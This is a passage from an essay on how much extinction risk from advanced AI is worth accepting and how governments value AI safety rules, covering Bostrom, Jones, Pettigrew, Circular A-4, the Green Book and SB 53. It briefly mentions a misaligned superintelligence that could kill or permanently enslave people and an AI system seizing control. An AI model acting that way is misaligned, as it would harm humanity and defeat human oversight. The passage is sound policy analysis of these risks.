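Haggstrom also objects that Bostrom puts people's wellbeing ahead of what they want. He would call it paternalism to reply that people would want the gamble if they understood their own interests. He thinks a launch should require informed consent from at least a solid majority of the world's population, but not from everyone, since that would amount to a ban. Half the respondents in the Australian survey refused even a 1% risk, which suggests that a solid majority might not consent.

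On the forum, Bostrom answered that an analyst can work out the trade-offs to inform a choice without deciding who should make it. This is a fair defence of the calculation, but it doesn't show that a regulator may act on the result. A majority vote has a drawback too, because it could override the people with the most to gain. At a 3% discount rate and no risk aversion, the simple model puts the highest acceptable risk of catastrophe at 87% for someone with five years left to live and 34% for someone with 60. Bostrom adds that giving priority to the badly off would favour an even earlier launch.

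Another objection concerns a footnote in which Bostrom lets the probability of doom stand, more generally, for the expected share of people who die. A reader on the forum pointed out that killing 97% of humanity for certain would then be worthwhile if it gave the other 3% a life of 1,400 years, because average remaining life would rise from 40 years to 42. Under the simple model, this is exactly as good as a 97% chance that everyone dies and a 3% chance that everyone gets 1,400 years. Almost everyone would find the certain killing monstrous, but the reader argued that it is the better of the two, because the survivors could have children and rebuild.

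Bostrom replied that the simple model shows only that life expectancy would rise, not that a 97% risk is acceptable. He went on to other models because the simple one ignores how the years are distributed and their diminishing value. But accounting for diminishing value doesn't remove the problem at the levels he uses. With γ = 0.26 and no discounting, killing up to 93% of people to give the rest 1,400 years still counts as worthwhile under the formula. A γ of 1 would rule that out, but it would also rule out a launch with a one-in-a-billion risk. Most people's objection is to killing some people for the benefit of others, and no value of γ represents that objection well.

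He also answered that seeking out and killing people may be morally different from allowing technology to progress, even if the expected results are the same. This distinction seems weaker for a government that knowingly licenses a launch at those odds. Finally, he said that a lottery would give everyone an equal chance but lead to extremely unequal outcomes, whereas extinction would be the same outcome for everyone. Fleurbaey's function supports this last point, since it counts shared deaths as less bad. Someone who wants humanity to survive would prefer the lottery for the reason the reader gave.

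Other forum readers questioned the outcomes that Bostrom compares. Some feared that a failed launch could leave people alive in permanent servitude, which would lower the acceptable risk if those people would rather be dead. However, Bostrom notes that a misaligned superintelligence might not kill everyone, which would raise the acceptable risk. Readers also complained that he never estimates the chance that ordinary medical research will make very long lives possible. He agrees that such a breakthrough would justify waiting longer. In the scenario where the system is ready now and the risk is 50%, a fall in ordinary mortality to 1 in 1,400 lengthens the best pause from 1.3 years to 6.3.

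### Why riches justify less risk than longer lives

Jones's *The A.I. Dilemma*, which appeared in a journal in 2024, weighs a 1% yearly risk of extinction against a different prize, consumption growth of 10% a year. A year of wellbeing at consumption c is

u(c) = ū + c^(1−η)/(1−η),

with the natural logarithm of c in place of the second part when η = 1. The constant ū sets the value of being alive compared with being dead, which scores 0. If today's consumption is 1 and a year of life is worth six times a year's consumption, ū is 6 at η = 1, 7 at η = 2 and 6.5 at η = 3.

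The planner decides how long to run the AI before switching it off for good. Another year of use multiplies consumption again but puts all wellbeing at risk. She should stop when

u(c)/[c × u′(c)] = 10%/1% = 10.

The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. It starts at 6 and rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and each further gain in consumption matters less to them. When it reaches 10, another year of growth is no longer worth the risk.

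| η | Years of use | Consumption at the end, compared with today | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.6 times | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.3 times | 2% |

The planner averages wellbeing in every case, so she accepts less risk at a higher η only because extra consumption adds less to wellbeing. At η = 2, even unlimited consumption would raise yearly wellbeing only from 6 to 7, so it could not justify a one-time gamble with a risk above 1 in 7. At η = 3, wellbeing could rise only to 6.5, and the limit is 1 in 13.

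Pure risk aversion would lower the acceptable risk further. Suppose a launch would either make everyone 55 times richer immediately or kill them all. A planner who maximises expected wellbeing would accept a risk of up to 40% at η = 1 and 14% at η = 2. A planner who instead used Buchak's cautious function r(p) = p^2.5 would accept only up to about 18% and 6%, respectively.

Much of this caution disappears if AI lengthens lives, the exception that Jones found. If AI halved everyone's yearly risk of death, people who could expect 40 more years would have 80. A planner who counted those years equally would accept a 50% risk of extinction for that benefit alone. The value of η doesn't affect this limit, because the extra years are the same good that extinction would take away. If AI also brought unlimited riches, the limit at η = 2 would be 57%, compared with 14% for the riches alone.

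Jones and Bostrom therefore disagree less than it appears from their headline figures. A planner who expects mainly higher incomes from AI should be very cautious if η is 2 or more, while one who expects centuries of healthy life may accept a large risk. Discounting and risk aversion over life-years still reduce the risk worth accepting in the second case. The 50% limit on acceptable risk for doubled lifespans falls to 40% at γ = 0.26, and to 23% with a 3% discount rate and no risk aversion. If narrower medical AI could deliver much of the extra life without the danger, those years should not count as a benefit of launching the dangerous system.

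### What would a planner pay to make AI safe?

Growiec and Prettner consider futures in which AI comes to outperform people at all economically valuable work. These range from unprecedented growth and abundance to human extinction caused by an AI that does not share humanity's goals. In their model, a planner can pay to remove the risk of extinction. If she built the AI at all, she would give up most of her consumption to remove a 10% risk, so they conclude that current spending on AI safety is far too low.

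Jones's wellbeing function helps explain why such large payments can be rational. Suppose again that a launch would make everyone 55 times richer, now with a 10% risk of extinction. This simplified case uses Jones's values, not Growiec and Prettner's full model. The last two columns show the most the planner would pay each year to have the AI without that risk.

| η | Wellbeing without AI | Safe AI | Risky AI, on average | Share of consumption she would give up | What would remain, compared with today |
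|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 10 | 9 | 63% | 20 times |
| 2 | 6 | 6.98 | 6.28 | 97% | 1.4 times |
| 3 | 6 | 6.50 | 5.85 | 98% | The same |

At η = 3, the planner would not build the risky AI, because it is worse than no AI. She would pay up to 98% of consumption for a safe version, at which point she would be as well off as without AI. At η = 2, she would build the risky version if it were the only one available, but would give up nearly all the new wealth to remove the risk. None of these payments would leave people poorer than they are now, because the money would come from income that AI creates.

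A government that has to pay for safety before AI raises incomes cannot draw on those gains. If consumption stayed at today's level and people faced the same 10% risk, the planner would permanently give up 45% of consumption to remove it at η = 1, 38% at η = 2 and 33% at η = 3. These payments are still very large, but they now fall as η rises, because giving up consumption hurts more when people are no richer than today. A higher η therefore strengthens the case for refusing a dangerous AI and for spending its profits on safety, but it can lower how much people should pay from their present incomes, which is the budget Jones considers in his later paper on spending.

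## Does risk aversion about the far future favour preventing extinction?

In Jones's and Bostrom's calculations, extinction is the worst thing AI can do, so a more risk-averse planner accepts less risk of it. Risk aversion may not favour preventing extinction once later generations are counted, because some futures could be worse than extinction, for example if a small oligarchy permanently enslaved everyone else. Survival is then also a gamble, and a risk-averse evaluator may value it at less than the average value of the possible futures, or even rank it below extinction.

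### When survival is the gamble

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, use figures that make this easy to see. Extinction is worth 0. If humanity survives, there is a 70% chance of a future worth +100 and a 30% chance of one worth −100. On average, survival is worth 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 100 = 40. An evaluator who uses Buchak's theory with r(p) = p² starts from the worst outcome and adds the improvement of 200, weighted by 0.7²:

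−100 + 0.49 × 200 = −2.

She would rather humanity went extinct. With the more cautious r(p) = p^2.5, survival is worth −18 to her. Under any risk function, survival can rank below extinction only if at least one possible future is worse than extinction (worth less than 0), as one is here.

However, a rule on AI only changes the risk of extinction, so a regulator never chooses between certain extinction and certain survival. With the same figures, the value of the future depends on that risk in an odd way.

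| Chance of extinction | Expected value | Value with r(p) = p² |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40 | −2 |
| 10% | 36 | −7 |
| 50% | 20 | −15.5 |
| 90% | 4 | −5.4 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 |

Someone who prefers certain extinction to certain survival would still want to remove a 10% risk of extinction, because removing it raises the value from −7 to −2. In Buchak's theory, the weight of an outcome depends on its rank. Extinction ranks between the good and bad futures, and a 10% chance of it reduces the weight of the good future by 0.093 but that of the bad future by only 0.043. With these figures, lowering the risk of extinction raises the value whenever the risk starts below about 48%.

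On this theory, an even chance of extinction or survival is worse than either certain extinction or certain survival, which is strange. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh get the same value, −15.5, in a story about two planets, and leave open whether such results are a strong reason to reject the theory.

A planner who is risk-averse in the more usual sense, with a utility that rises ever more slowly with total welfare, avoids this oddity. If she maximises the expected value of 1 − e^(−x/100), where x is total welfare, survival has an expected utility of −0.07 and extinction 0. Expected utility changes in proportion to probability, so reducing the risk of extinction lowers her expected utility whatever the initial risk.

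### Pettigrew's four futures

In *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, Pettigrew (2022) uses this possibility to challenge longtermism, the view that the most urgent priorities are to make humanity's future long and good. He measures value in years of extremely happy life and assumes four possible futures.

| Future | Value | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Long and happy: 10 billion people for a billion years | 10^19 | 1 in 100,000 |
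| Middling: long but mediocre, or happy but shorter | 10^11 | About 99% |
| Extinction within a century | 10^4 | 1% |
| Long and miserable | −10^19 | 1 in 10 million |

A donor can give to a charity that lowers the chance of extinction by 1 in 100,000, or to one that raises the chance of a peaceful, painless extinction by the same amount. The chances of the other three futures adjust in proportion. Giving to the first charity adds about a billion happy years on average, because the happy future is 100 times as likely as the miserable one.

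With r(p) = p^1.5, the ranking reverses. This is moderate risk aversion: someone with this function values a 50% chance of 100 and otherwise nothing at about 35. It reduces the weight of the happy future from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 30 million and raises the weight of the miserable one from 1 in 10 million to about 1 in 7 million. Preventing extinction makes both futures more likely, and the miserable one now has more weight.

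Pettigrew finds that this ranking holds at an exponent of 1.5 or more, whatever the initial risk of extinction. It is less secure if art, science and other achievements add value beyond the happiness they bring. At 1.5, the ranking reverses if they make the happy future three times as good, but at 1.6 it still holds if they make it eight times as good. He also considers the case where both charities could improve the futures that remain. At 1.5, fairly small improvements are enough to favour preventing extinction. At 2, preventing extinction is still not favoured even if happy futures become 18 times as likely, and middling futures nine times as likely, relative to miserable ones.

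The value of the middling future is more doubtful. If a population of 10 billion lasts a billion years and the total is only 10^11, a year of life is worth a hundred-millionth of a happy year, or about a third of a second of happy life. Pettigrew assumes the same quality of life for the century before extinction. If 10 billion people in the middling future instead lived half as well as in the happy one, for 200 years, that future would be worth 10^12, and preventing extinction would be the better choice at an exponent of 1.5. At 2.5, it would be the better choice if the middling future lasted slightly longer.

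The result also depends on the odds. If the happy future had a 1-in-10 chance and were still 100 times as likely as the miserable one, preventing extinction would be the better choice even with r(p) = p^2.5. Pettigrew has shown that a risk-averse utilitarian could reach his alarming conclusion, but his figures give her little reason to accept it. He says he does not know what to conclude and does not want readers to redirect their donations.

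Pettigrew also extends the argument to people who are not risk-averse. In his example, eight climbers are roped together below a dangerous stretch, and their leader has to decide whether to go on without consulting them. Five would go on and three would turn back. Pettigrew thinks she should turn back, and for this reason he gives cautious people extra weight when he averages people's risk functions. Since most people seem to be risk-averse, and he expects future people to be too, he concludes that even a risk-neutral donor should judge the far future cautiously.

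Kowalczyk and Venkatesh explain the climbing case more simply, by saying that the leader should not expose people to serious harm without their consent. Their explanation also allows a surgeon to perform a risky but worthwhile operation on a consenting patient, even if the surgeon does not know the patient's general attitude to risk. If they are right, the climbing case does not support averaging.

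### Can anyone defer to people who may never exist?

Buchak meant her rule of assuming the greatest reasonable caution to cover future people too, but she had in mind roughly the next 200 years. In her climate example, the same future people live with the result of either policy, whereas a policy on extinction affects whether future people exist at all.

Mogensen argues that a regulator cannot defer to the risk attitudes of people who might never exist. To defer to someone's attitude to risk, the regulator has to value her prospects with her own risk function, which requires a level of wellbeing for her in every possible outcome. Mogensen denies that she has any level of wellbeing in outcomes where she never exists. Some philosophers set it at zero, but he finds this as incredible as the idea that logic has a temperature.

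The regulator might try to avoid the problem by grouping outcomes according to who exists in them. She would value each person's prospects within a group, add them up, and then apply the risk function across the groups. Mogensen rejects this method using an example from Timothy Luke Williamson. In it, three outcomes are equally likely, and everyone has the risk function r(p) = p².

| Person | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 | Outcome 3 |
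|---|---|---|---|
| Afryea | 4 | 10 | 0 |
| Beom-seok | Never exists | 0 | 10 |
| Csaba | 0 | 0 | Never exists |

Each outcome has a different population, so the regulator uses the totals, which are 4, 10 and 10. The policy is worth 4 + (2/3)² × 6 = 6.67.

Now suppose Csaba also exists in outcome 3, with a life worth 1, and nothing else changes. Outcomes 2 and 3 then have the same population, so the regulator first has to value each person's prospects across the two. Afryea has an even chance of 10 or 0, worth 0.25 × 10 = 2.5 to her. Beom-seok's prospects are also worth 2.5, and Csaba's are worth 0.25, for a total of 5.25. The policy is now worth only 4 + (2/3)² × 1.25 = 4.56, so adding a life worth living has lowered the policy's value even though nobody else is worse off.

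Pettigrew's own method avoids this difficulty because it applies one averaged risk function to total welfare, which is defined however many people exist. Mogensen objects, as he did when the population was fixed, that this method can override what everyone affected wants for themselves. The utilitarians Pettigrew is addressing also cannot accept a duty to defer, since they care only about good outcomes. These objections undermine the claim that every donor must be cautious on behalf of future people, but they do not apply to a utilitarian who is herself risk-averse about total welfare.

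Policies can also change future people's attitudes to risk. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh imagine a woman who could have a child in her twenties or a different child in her thirties. The earlier child would be equally likely to have a very happy or a very unhappy life, and would grow up cautious. The later child would certainly have a satisfied life, and would grow up to love risk. A cautious person would choose to wait and a risk-lover would choose not to, so whichever child she has, her choice goes against that child's attitude to risk.

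Pettigrew's partial answer is that a donor should be cautious if every population that might exist would be cautious. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh doubt that this condition will be met. They also reply that the puzzle returns if some of those populations would be more cautious than others.

### A longer future or a better one

In *The case for strong longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) reach nearly the opposite conclusion from Pettigrew. They write that risk aversion seems to strengthen their case because the measures they favour reduce catastrophic risks. This does not always hold for extinction. They define risk aversion in the usual way, and the planner who maximised 1 − e^(−x/100) was risk-averse in that sense when she ranked survival below extinction.

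Greaves and MacAskill have a better argument about AI. They consider cases where a superintelligent system could lock in a bad order for a very long time, but a large population would exist either way. Safety work would then improve those lives rather than determine whether there will be any. They point out that such work would be worthwhile even if humanity's survival were bad on average.

Risk aversion makes this kind of work more valuable. With r(p) = p², raising the chance of the good future from 70% to 80% increases the value of the survival gamble from −2 to 28, a gain of 30, compared with 20 for a risk-neutral evaluator.

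Kowalczyk and Venkatesh similarly argue against Pettigrew that, whatever someone's attitude to risk, it is better to replace a given chance of a miserable future with a chance of a good one than with a chance of extinction. They suggest working directly against permanent totalitarianism, war and factory farming. They also expect that any realistic attempt to hasten extinction would be violent and might make a miserable future more likely.

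The case for an AI rule therefore depends heavily on what the futures it saves are like. A rule that stops an AI system from seizing control may prevent lasting oppression as well as extinction, which gives a risk-averse evaluator strong reason to support it. But if the rule only prevented extinction, and 30% of the futures it saved were terrible, she would still face the survival gamble.

### Disliking the risk of having made no difference

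The arguments so far concern risk aversion about how good the world turns out to be. An official or a donor may instead worry that her own effort will achieve nothing. She is then risk-averse about the difference between what happens if she acts and what would have happened otherwise.

Risk aversion about outcomes and risk aversion about the difference a rule makes can have opposite effects on the rule's value. For example, a rule that removes a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing a million life-years saves 1,000 life-years in expectation. With the weighting function r(p) = p², the rule is worth 1,999 life-years if we apply the function to the outcome, but only 1 if we apply it to the difference the rule makes.

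| Attitude | Worth as much as saving this many life-years for certain |
|---|---|
| Risk-neutral | 1,000 |
| Averse to risk in how the world turns out | About 2,000 |
| Averse to risk in the difference made | 1 |

As before, this function almost doubles the weight of a 1-in-1,000 catastrophe. But the regulation changes nothing in 999 cases out of 1,000. Someone who cares about the difference she makes gives the remaining chance of a large success a weight of only 0.001², or one in a million, so she would rather save two life-years for certain.

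Pettigrew notes that saving 100 young children from a fatal illness would add about 7,000 life-years. If his donor could do that for certain with the same money, and was averse to risk in the difference she makes, she would refuse both extinction charities, because either would probably change nothing and might do enormous harm.

A private donor may reasonably want to know that her money did some good, but this attitude is hard to defend in a regulator. Suppose that 1,000 agencies each choose between saving two life-years for certain and an independent 1-in-1,000 chance of saving a million. If they all choose the certain option, they save 2,000 life-years. If they all take the chance, they save a million on average, and there is a 63% chance that at least one of them succeeds. A single ministry with the same attitude that ran all 1,000 programmes would value the chances at 400,000 life-years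 or more, and so would take them. Whether the better option was chosen would therefore depend on how officials divided up the work, which the public has no reason to care about.

### If only people now alive count

Most of these problems do not arise for a regulator who counts only people now alive. Those people exist whatever she does, so each person's prospects are well defined, and she can ask them about their attitudes to risk. Greaves and MacAskill explain that, on a view that counts only effects on particular people, the absence of later generations is not in itself bad. The harm of extinction is then the years of life that people now alive would lose.

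For those people, survival is a gamble only if AI might leave them worse off than dead. Suppose a woman would have either 40 good years or 40 years as bad as the good ones are good. If she is risk-neutral, she prefers surviving to dying now unless the chance of the bad outcome is above 50%. If she is risk-averse with r(p) = p^2.5, that threshold falls to about 24%. A regulator would need evidence that the bad outcome is at least that likely before her risk aversion could make survival worse for her than death, and otherwise her risk aversion favours preventing extinction.

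Many regulators fall in between, because they count later generations but discount them. Greaves and MacAskill accept that even a modest rate of pure time preference would defeat their argument. At the Green Book's rate of 0.5% a year, an endless future of constant wellbeing counts for as much as 200 undiscounted years. These regulators still have to consider people who may never exist, so Mogensen's objection to deference still applies. But the value of Pettigrew's miserable future would shrink from −10^19 to about −2 × 10^12. Its badness would then be only twice the goodness of an endless future at half the happiness, and at odds of 1 in 10 million it would hardly affect their decisions.

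## What do official appraisal rules allow, and what do they imply for AI rules?

Regulators seldom choose their own attitude to risk. In the US and the UK, they have to defend an AI rule in the terms that government manuals for appraising policy allow.

### What American agencies may assume

US agencies analyse their rules under an executive order that President Clinton issued in 1993. McCabe, who helped write clean-air rules at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), explains in *EPA’s new way of evaluating pollution rules hands deregulators a sledgehammer* (2026) that the order still applies. It requires agencies to consider all costs and benefits, including those that are "difficult to quantify, but nevertheless essential to consider". The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets out how to do this in a manual called Circular A-4, and its Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs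 (OIRA) reviews the agencies' analyses.

The 2003 edition of OMB's Circular A-4 says agencies should generally assume risk neutrality. OMB conceded that society may not always be risk-neutral, and it allows agencies to make a different assumption if they explain why. An agency could therefore assume risk aversion when analyzing an AI rule and stay within the guidance, but it would have to persuade OIRA.

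Other parts of the 2003 edition matter at least as much for a catastrophe. If a rule's yearly effects reach $1 billion, the agency has to analyse the uncertainty formally, and it may ask experts for probabilities where it has no data. OMB discourages relying on worst-case estimates, because agencies can't calculate an expected benefit from them. When an agency can't quantify an important benefit, it should do a break-even analysis, which works out how large the benefit would have to be to justify the cost.

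An AI safety rule that costs $1 billion would break even if it prevented 100 expected deaths, assuming a value of a statistical life (VSL) of $10 million. In a country of 330 million people, that is equivalent to reducing the chance that everyone dies by 1 in 3.3 million. The agency can report this figure without knowing how dangerous AI is, and readers can judge whether the rule would reduce the risk by that much.

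Mondaq's *Why Is Risk Aversion Unaccounted for in Environmental Policy Evaluations* objects to the default of risk neutrality. When only a rule's own costs and benefits are uncertain, a large population shares the risk, and the average is a fair summary. But some rules reduce an existing danger, such as catastrophic climate change, and the circular treats both kinds of rule alike.

Accounting for risk aversion can greatly increase the estimated benefit of a rule. Suppose that without the rule there is a 1% chance that everyone's consumption halves, so the average loss is 0.5%. With η = 2, people would value this gamble the same as having about 99% of today's consumption for certain, an amount economists call the certainty equivalent. Removing the risk is therefore worth about 1% of consumption, twice the average loss.

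OMB revised the circular in November 2023 and gave agencies guidance on risk aversion and certainty equivalents, though expected values remained the usual starting point. OMB (2023) addressed public comments on the risk aversion changes. The National Law Review reported that OMB also dropped the 7% discount rate and set rates that fall to 1.1% for distant effects.

The revision did not last. According to GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* (2023), it applied to proposed rules from March 2024 and to the remaining final rules from January 2025. At the end of that January, the White House (2025) ordered OMB to revoke it and restore the 2003 edition. Viscusi (2025), in *Circular A-4 Peer Review Comments and Guidance for Future Revisions*, thinks any Republican administration would probably have done the same, because most of the changes made it easier for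 a regulation to pass. By contrast, administrations of both parties had used the 2003 edition for two decades. Cordes (2026), one of the eight experts who reviewed OMB's draft, maintains in *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship* that the 2003 edition still needs updating.

As of late 2026, agencies must again use risk neutrality by default and explain any departure from it. Leiserson (2026) notes in *Reforming regulation* that the White House still requires a formal cost-benefit analysis for most economically significant regulations. The 2025 order also has a "ten-for-one" rule, which requires an agency that wants a new regulation to find ten others to eliminate. This makes an expensive AI rule harder to issue, however large its benefits.

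### When an uncertain benefit gets no number

In January 2026 the EPA made a change that may matter more than the return to risk neutrality. Mondaq's *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math* (2026) reports that the agency had long compared the cost of cutting emissions with the money value of better health. The EPA said that those health values had conveyed more certainty than the evidence warranted. It would stop calculating them while it looked for other techniques, but would still estimate the emissions avoided. McCabe says that the change covers fine particles and the pollutants that form smog.

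A range of figures would address the EPA's valid concern that a single figure can look more certain than it is. Leaving the benefit out does not, because officials who compare only the dollar totals treat the omitted benefit as zero, which is lower than any estimate the agency could defend. Economists have spent four decades measuring the health effects of air pollution, and nobody has comparable evidence about an AI catastrophe. Under the EPA's new standard, an analysis of an AI rule would therefore give its cost in dollars but describe its main benefit only in words.

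Congress can limit how much cost-benefit analysis affects a rule. According to Mondaq, the Clean Air Act directs the EPA to regulate pollution without weighing industry's costs against the monetary value of public health, so the analysis informs the public more than it determines the standard. Under a similar federal AI law, legislators could set the level of protection and agencies could look for the cheapest way to reach it.

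### What the Green Book asks for

Under the Green Book, British officials estimate the expected costs and benefits of each option, correct for their own over-optimism, and test how the result changes under other assumptions. They also calculate switching values, which show how far an input would have to move before a different option became best. For an AI rule, calculating switching values is the same exercise as the American break-even analysis.

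The Green Book has no general multiplier for risk aversion about the number of deaths. It allows for caution mainly through the discount rate and real-options methods. Real-options methods could favour a temporary limit on training large models because ministers can lift it later.

When nobody can put a monetary value on a benefit, officials can design two versions of a policy, one with the feature that produces the benefit and one without it. The difference in cost between them is the price of that feature. Ministers can then decide whether, say, £500 million is a reasonable price for making outside experts test the most powerful models. They apply their own attitude to risk when they decide, so the analyst doesn't have to guess it.

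The value a country puts on preventing a death probably matters more than any of these provisions. British departments have long used roughly £2 million and American agencies use about $10 million, so cutting everyone's risk of death by 1 in 10,000 is worth about £200 a person in Britain and $1,000 in the United States. The same rule could pass a cost-benefit test in the United States and fail one in Britain, even if officials in both countries were risk-neutral and agreed about the danger.

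### What legislators counted when they wrote AI laws

In the impact assessment published with its proposal for the EU AI Act in April 2021, the European Commission estimated that a supplier would spend €6,000 to €7,000 to make an average high-risk system, worth about €170,000, comply with the law. Checking compliance could cost another €3,000 to €7,500, and a business using the system would spend €5,000 to €8,000 a year on human oversight. The Commission described the benefits to safety and fundamental rights but did not estimate their total value in money, and it did not quantify catastrophic harm.

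The original estimates were based on systems that screen job applicants, score borrowers or control machinery. Negotiators later added the duties for general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", so the estimates do not cover the part of the Act most relevant to AI catastrophe.

American states appraise bills more narrowly. In California, New York and Illinois, the fiscal analysis of a bill estimates only its effect on government spending and revenue. For a law on frontier models, the most capable AI systems, it might count a few more staff in an emergency office or the attorney general's department, but it would not count lives saved. California asks its agencies for a fuller assessment, including benefits, when they write a major regulation, but it doesn't ask for one when legislators pass a statute.

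California's 2025 law, SB 53, covers risks of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. These thresholds determine which dangers a developer has to plan for, and they are not estimates of expected harm.

They also show why an analyst has to specify the disaster before valuing a law against it. Suppose a law like this costs $10 million a year. If the disaster is an incident that does $1 billion of damage, the law breaks even by lowering its yearly probability by one percentage point. If the disaster kills all 39 million Californians, and each life is valued at $10 million, a reduction of 1 in 39 million is enough. Both events count as catastrophes under the statute, but the required reductions differ by a factor of 390,000, which is far more than the difference made by any attitude to risk considered so far.

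### Agencies that never start

The Institute for Law and AI published two proposals in 2022 to include catastrophes in American cost-benefit analysis. In one, Phillips-Robins observed that no public regulatory assessment had tried to value rules against hostile or misaligned AI. The proposal would amend Circular A-4 so that agencies estimate the probabilities and effects of such dangers, give fat tails proper weight, and add a written argument whenever the numbers depend on a tiny chance of an enormous loss. An executive order would also require each relevant agency to send OIRA a yearly plan with expert estimates of the risks in its field and proposals for reducing them.

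He would also stop agencies from ignoring a risk because its probability falls below some cut-off. Some agencies do this, and the Supreme Court has sometimes allowed them to treat a small and uncertain chance of disaster as zero. He argues that a 99.999% chance of saving a million lives is clearly better than saving one life for certain. He then lowers the chance slightly, makes the number of lives much larger, and repeats this many times. If every step is an improvement, a minuscule chance of saving an immense number of people must be better than saving one person for certain, so anyone who wants a cut-off has to say which step was not an improvement.

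Phillips-Robins wants to limit how far agencies take this reasoning, so he asks them to explain the case for a rule in words. The requirement seems sensible for AI, since a break-even figure alone doesn't show how a rule would prevent harm. But it gives an official who dislikes a rule an easy reason to reject it, because almost any account of an unprecedented disaster can seem implausible.

Livermore (2022), in *Catastrophic Risk Review*, argues that better methods of analysis would achieve little without different procedures. OIRA reviews the rules agencies propose, and agencies choose their topics under pressure from courts, Congress, the White House and interest groups. An agency that never proposes an AI rule never has to calculate the cost of its inaction. Courts don't usually correct this, because they won't strike down one rule on the grounds that the agency could have done more good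 with another.

Livermore calls the view that agencies are always eager to regulate a caricature. If it were true, this arrangement would work well, because OIRA would only have to restrain them. He proposes that OIRA lead a review of catastrophic risks across government, with at least one round of public comment, to look for measures whose benefits exceed their costs. These could include research subsidies and new legislation. As precedents, OIRA under George W. Bush sent agencies letters that prompted them to act on neglected problems, and under Barack Obama it had them re-examine their old rules.

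OIRA would need more money and staff for this, and a White House that dislikes regulation could use the same powers to remove safety rules. Some of the Bush letters asked agencies to loosen regulations. Livermore's point about procedure still holds, because an agency's attitude to risk matters only if the agency does the analysis. He also believes that many neglected measures would pass a cost-benefit test even with existing methods, and other researchers have done the calculations.

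### A $400 billion programme, line by line

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes*, Shulman and Thornley want to show that a government can justify a large programme without giving any weight to future generations. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. Using estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord, they put the risk over the next century at 10% from AI, 3% from engineered pandemics and 5% from nuclear war. The combined risk is at least 17%, or about 1.85% per decade if the risk stays constant over the century.

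Their ten-year programme includes vaccines, protective equipment, wastewater monitoring for new pathogens, measures against nuclear war, and research on AI safety and governance. They assume that it lowers the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, about a twentieth of the total risk.

| Input | Value | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cut in the chance of a global catastrophe | 0.1 percentage points | |
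| Share of people killed if it happens | At least 5 in 9 | Each American's risk falls by 0.055 points |
| US population | 330 million | 181,500 deaths prevented on average |
| VSL | $7 million | $1.27 trillion |
| Discounting over ten years | 7% a year | $646 billion |
| Cost | $400 billion | Benefits are 1.6 times costs |

Several of these choices are cautious and lower the estimated net benefit. The calculation takes the lowest VSL in the US Department of Transportation's range and the highest discount rate that OMB uses, and it assumes that the government pays the full cost at the start while the benefit arrives only at the end. It also leaves out benefits to foreigners and the benefits of preventing smaller disasters. Americans already alive would gain about 80% of the life-years saved, and the value of their share alone, about $517 billion, exceeds the cost.

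If the programme lowered the risk by 0.5 points, which Shulman and Thornley consider a better estimate, benefits would be about eight times costs. If the analysis also used the department's main VSL of $11.8 million and a 3% discount rate, benefits would be 20 times costs.

Some official methods give a less favourable result. Shulman and Thornley also value the 0.1-point cut in QALYs. At $100,000 each, the benefit is $412 billion, which barely covers the cost. At $50,000, a threshold that American health researchers often cite, the benefit would be half that, and the programme as a whole would fail the cost-benefit test. Shulman and Thornley reply that the lower threshold has no particular justification and that nobody has updated it for inflation. An agency that used it would still reach the opposite decision, even if it accepted all their probabilities.

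The least certain input is the 0.1-point reduction in risk. Shulman and Thornley ask the reader to imagine 1,000 worlds that, as far as anyone can tell, are like ours, and claim that the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one of them. They call this a low bar, but they are judging what is plausible rather than measuring it. If the true reduction is below about 0.06 points, the programme no longer passes the cautious version of the calculation.

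A further objection is that a programme can pass a cost-benefit test as a whole even if much of the money in it is wasted. Suppose the first $200 billion produces 80% of the benefit, or $517 billion, and the second $200 billion produces the other $129 billion. The programme still passes, but the second half loses $71 billion, so the government would do better to stop halfway. Shulman and Thornley propose funding each measure that passes a cost-benefit test, which would avoid this mistake. But their calculation does not show which measures would pass, and a programme with an overall benefit-cost ratio of 1.6 could easily include some that fail.

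The problem is serious for AI because AI measures account for so little of the programme's cost. The itemised costs come to about $320 billion, of which roughly 94% is for biological threats and at most $10 billion is for AI. Shulman and Thornley can defend the pandemic measures separately by citing the losses from COVID-19, but AI has no comparable record of losses. COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, so lowering the yearly chance of another such pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would be worth $32 billion a year.

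However, $10 billion is a small sum to justify. With the cautious inputs in the table, spending it on AI research is worthwhile if the research lowers the chance of a global catastrophe by at least 1 in 65,000. Someone who thinks the danger is negligible or the research useless can still reject the spending. But anyone who accepts Ord's estimate could reject it only by believing that the research would remove less than about 1/700 of the decade's risk from AI.

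### What drives Jones's larger budget?

Jones reaches much larger sums in his paper on spending. At a VSL of $10 million, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person. If the danger lies in the next two decades, the country could spread that amount over 20 years, spending about 5% of GDP a year. In most of the scenarios Jones models, spending at least 1% of GDP a year (about $280 billion for the United States) is justified, even if future generations are given no weight.

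He compares this with COVID-19. Americans gave up economic activity worth about 4% of GDP to deal with a mortality risk of about 0.3%, and many experts think the risk from AI is at least as large. The comparison shows that a rich country will make a sacrifice of this size, but not that the size was right. If a life is valued at $10 million, removing a 0.3% risk of death would have been worth $30,000 a person, nearly nine times 4% of today's GDP per person.

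The $100,000 figure doubles if either the VSL or the risk doubles. It applies only if the spending removes the whole risk. If a country spent 1% of GDP a year for 20 years, each person would pay about $17,000 in total, and the spending would have to remove at least 17% of a 1% risk to be worthwhile.

The best budget also depends on how effective the spending is. A simplified example, which is not Jones's own model, assumes that the risk is 1%, the spending lasts ten years, and each additional fixed amount of spending halves the remaining risk. The budget is best when the last dollar buys a dollar's worth of safety. The last column gives the best budget for a planner with the cautious risk function r(p) = p^2.5.

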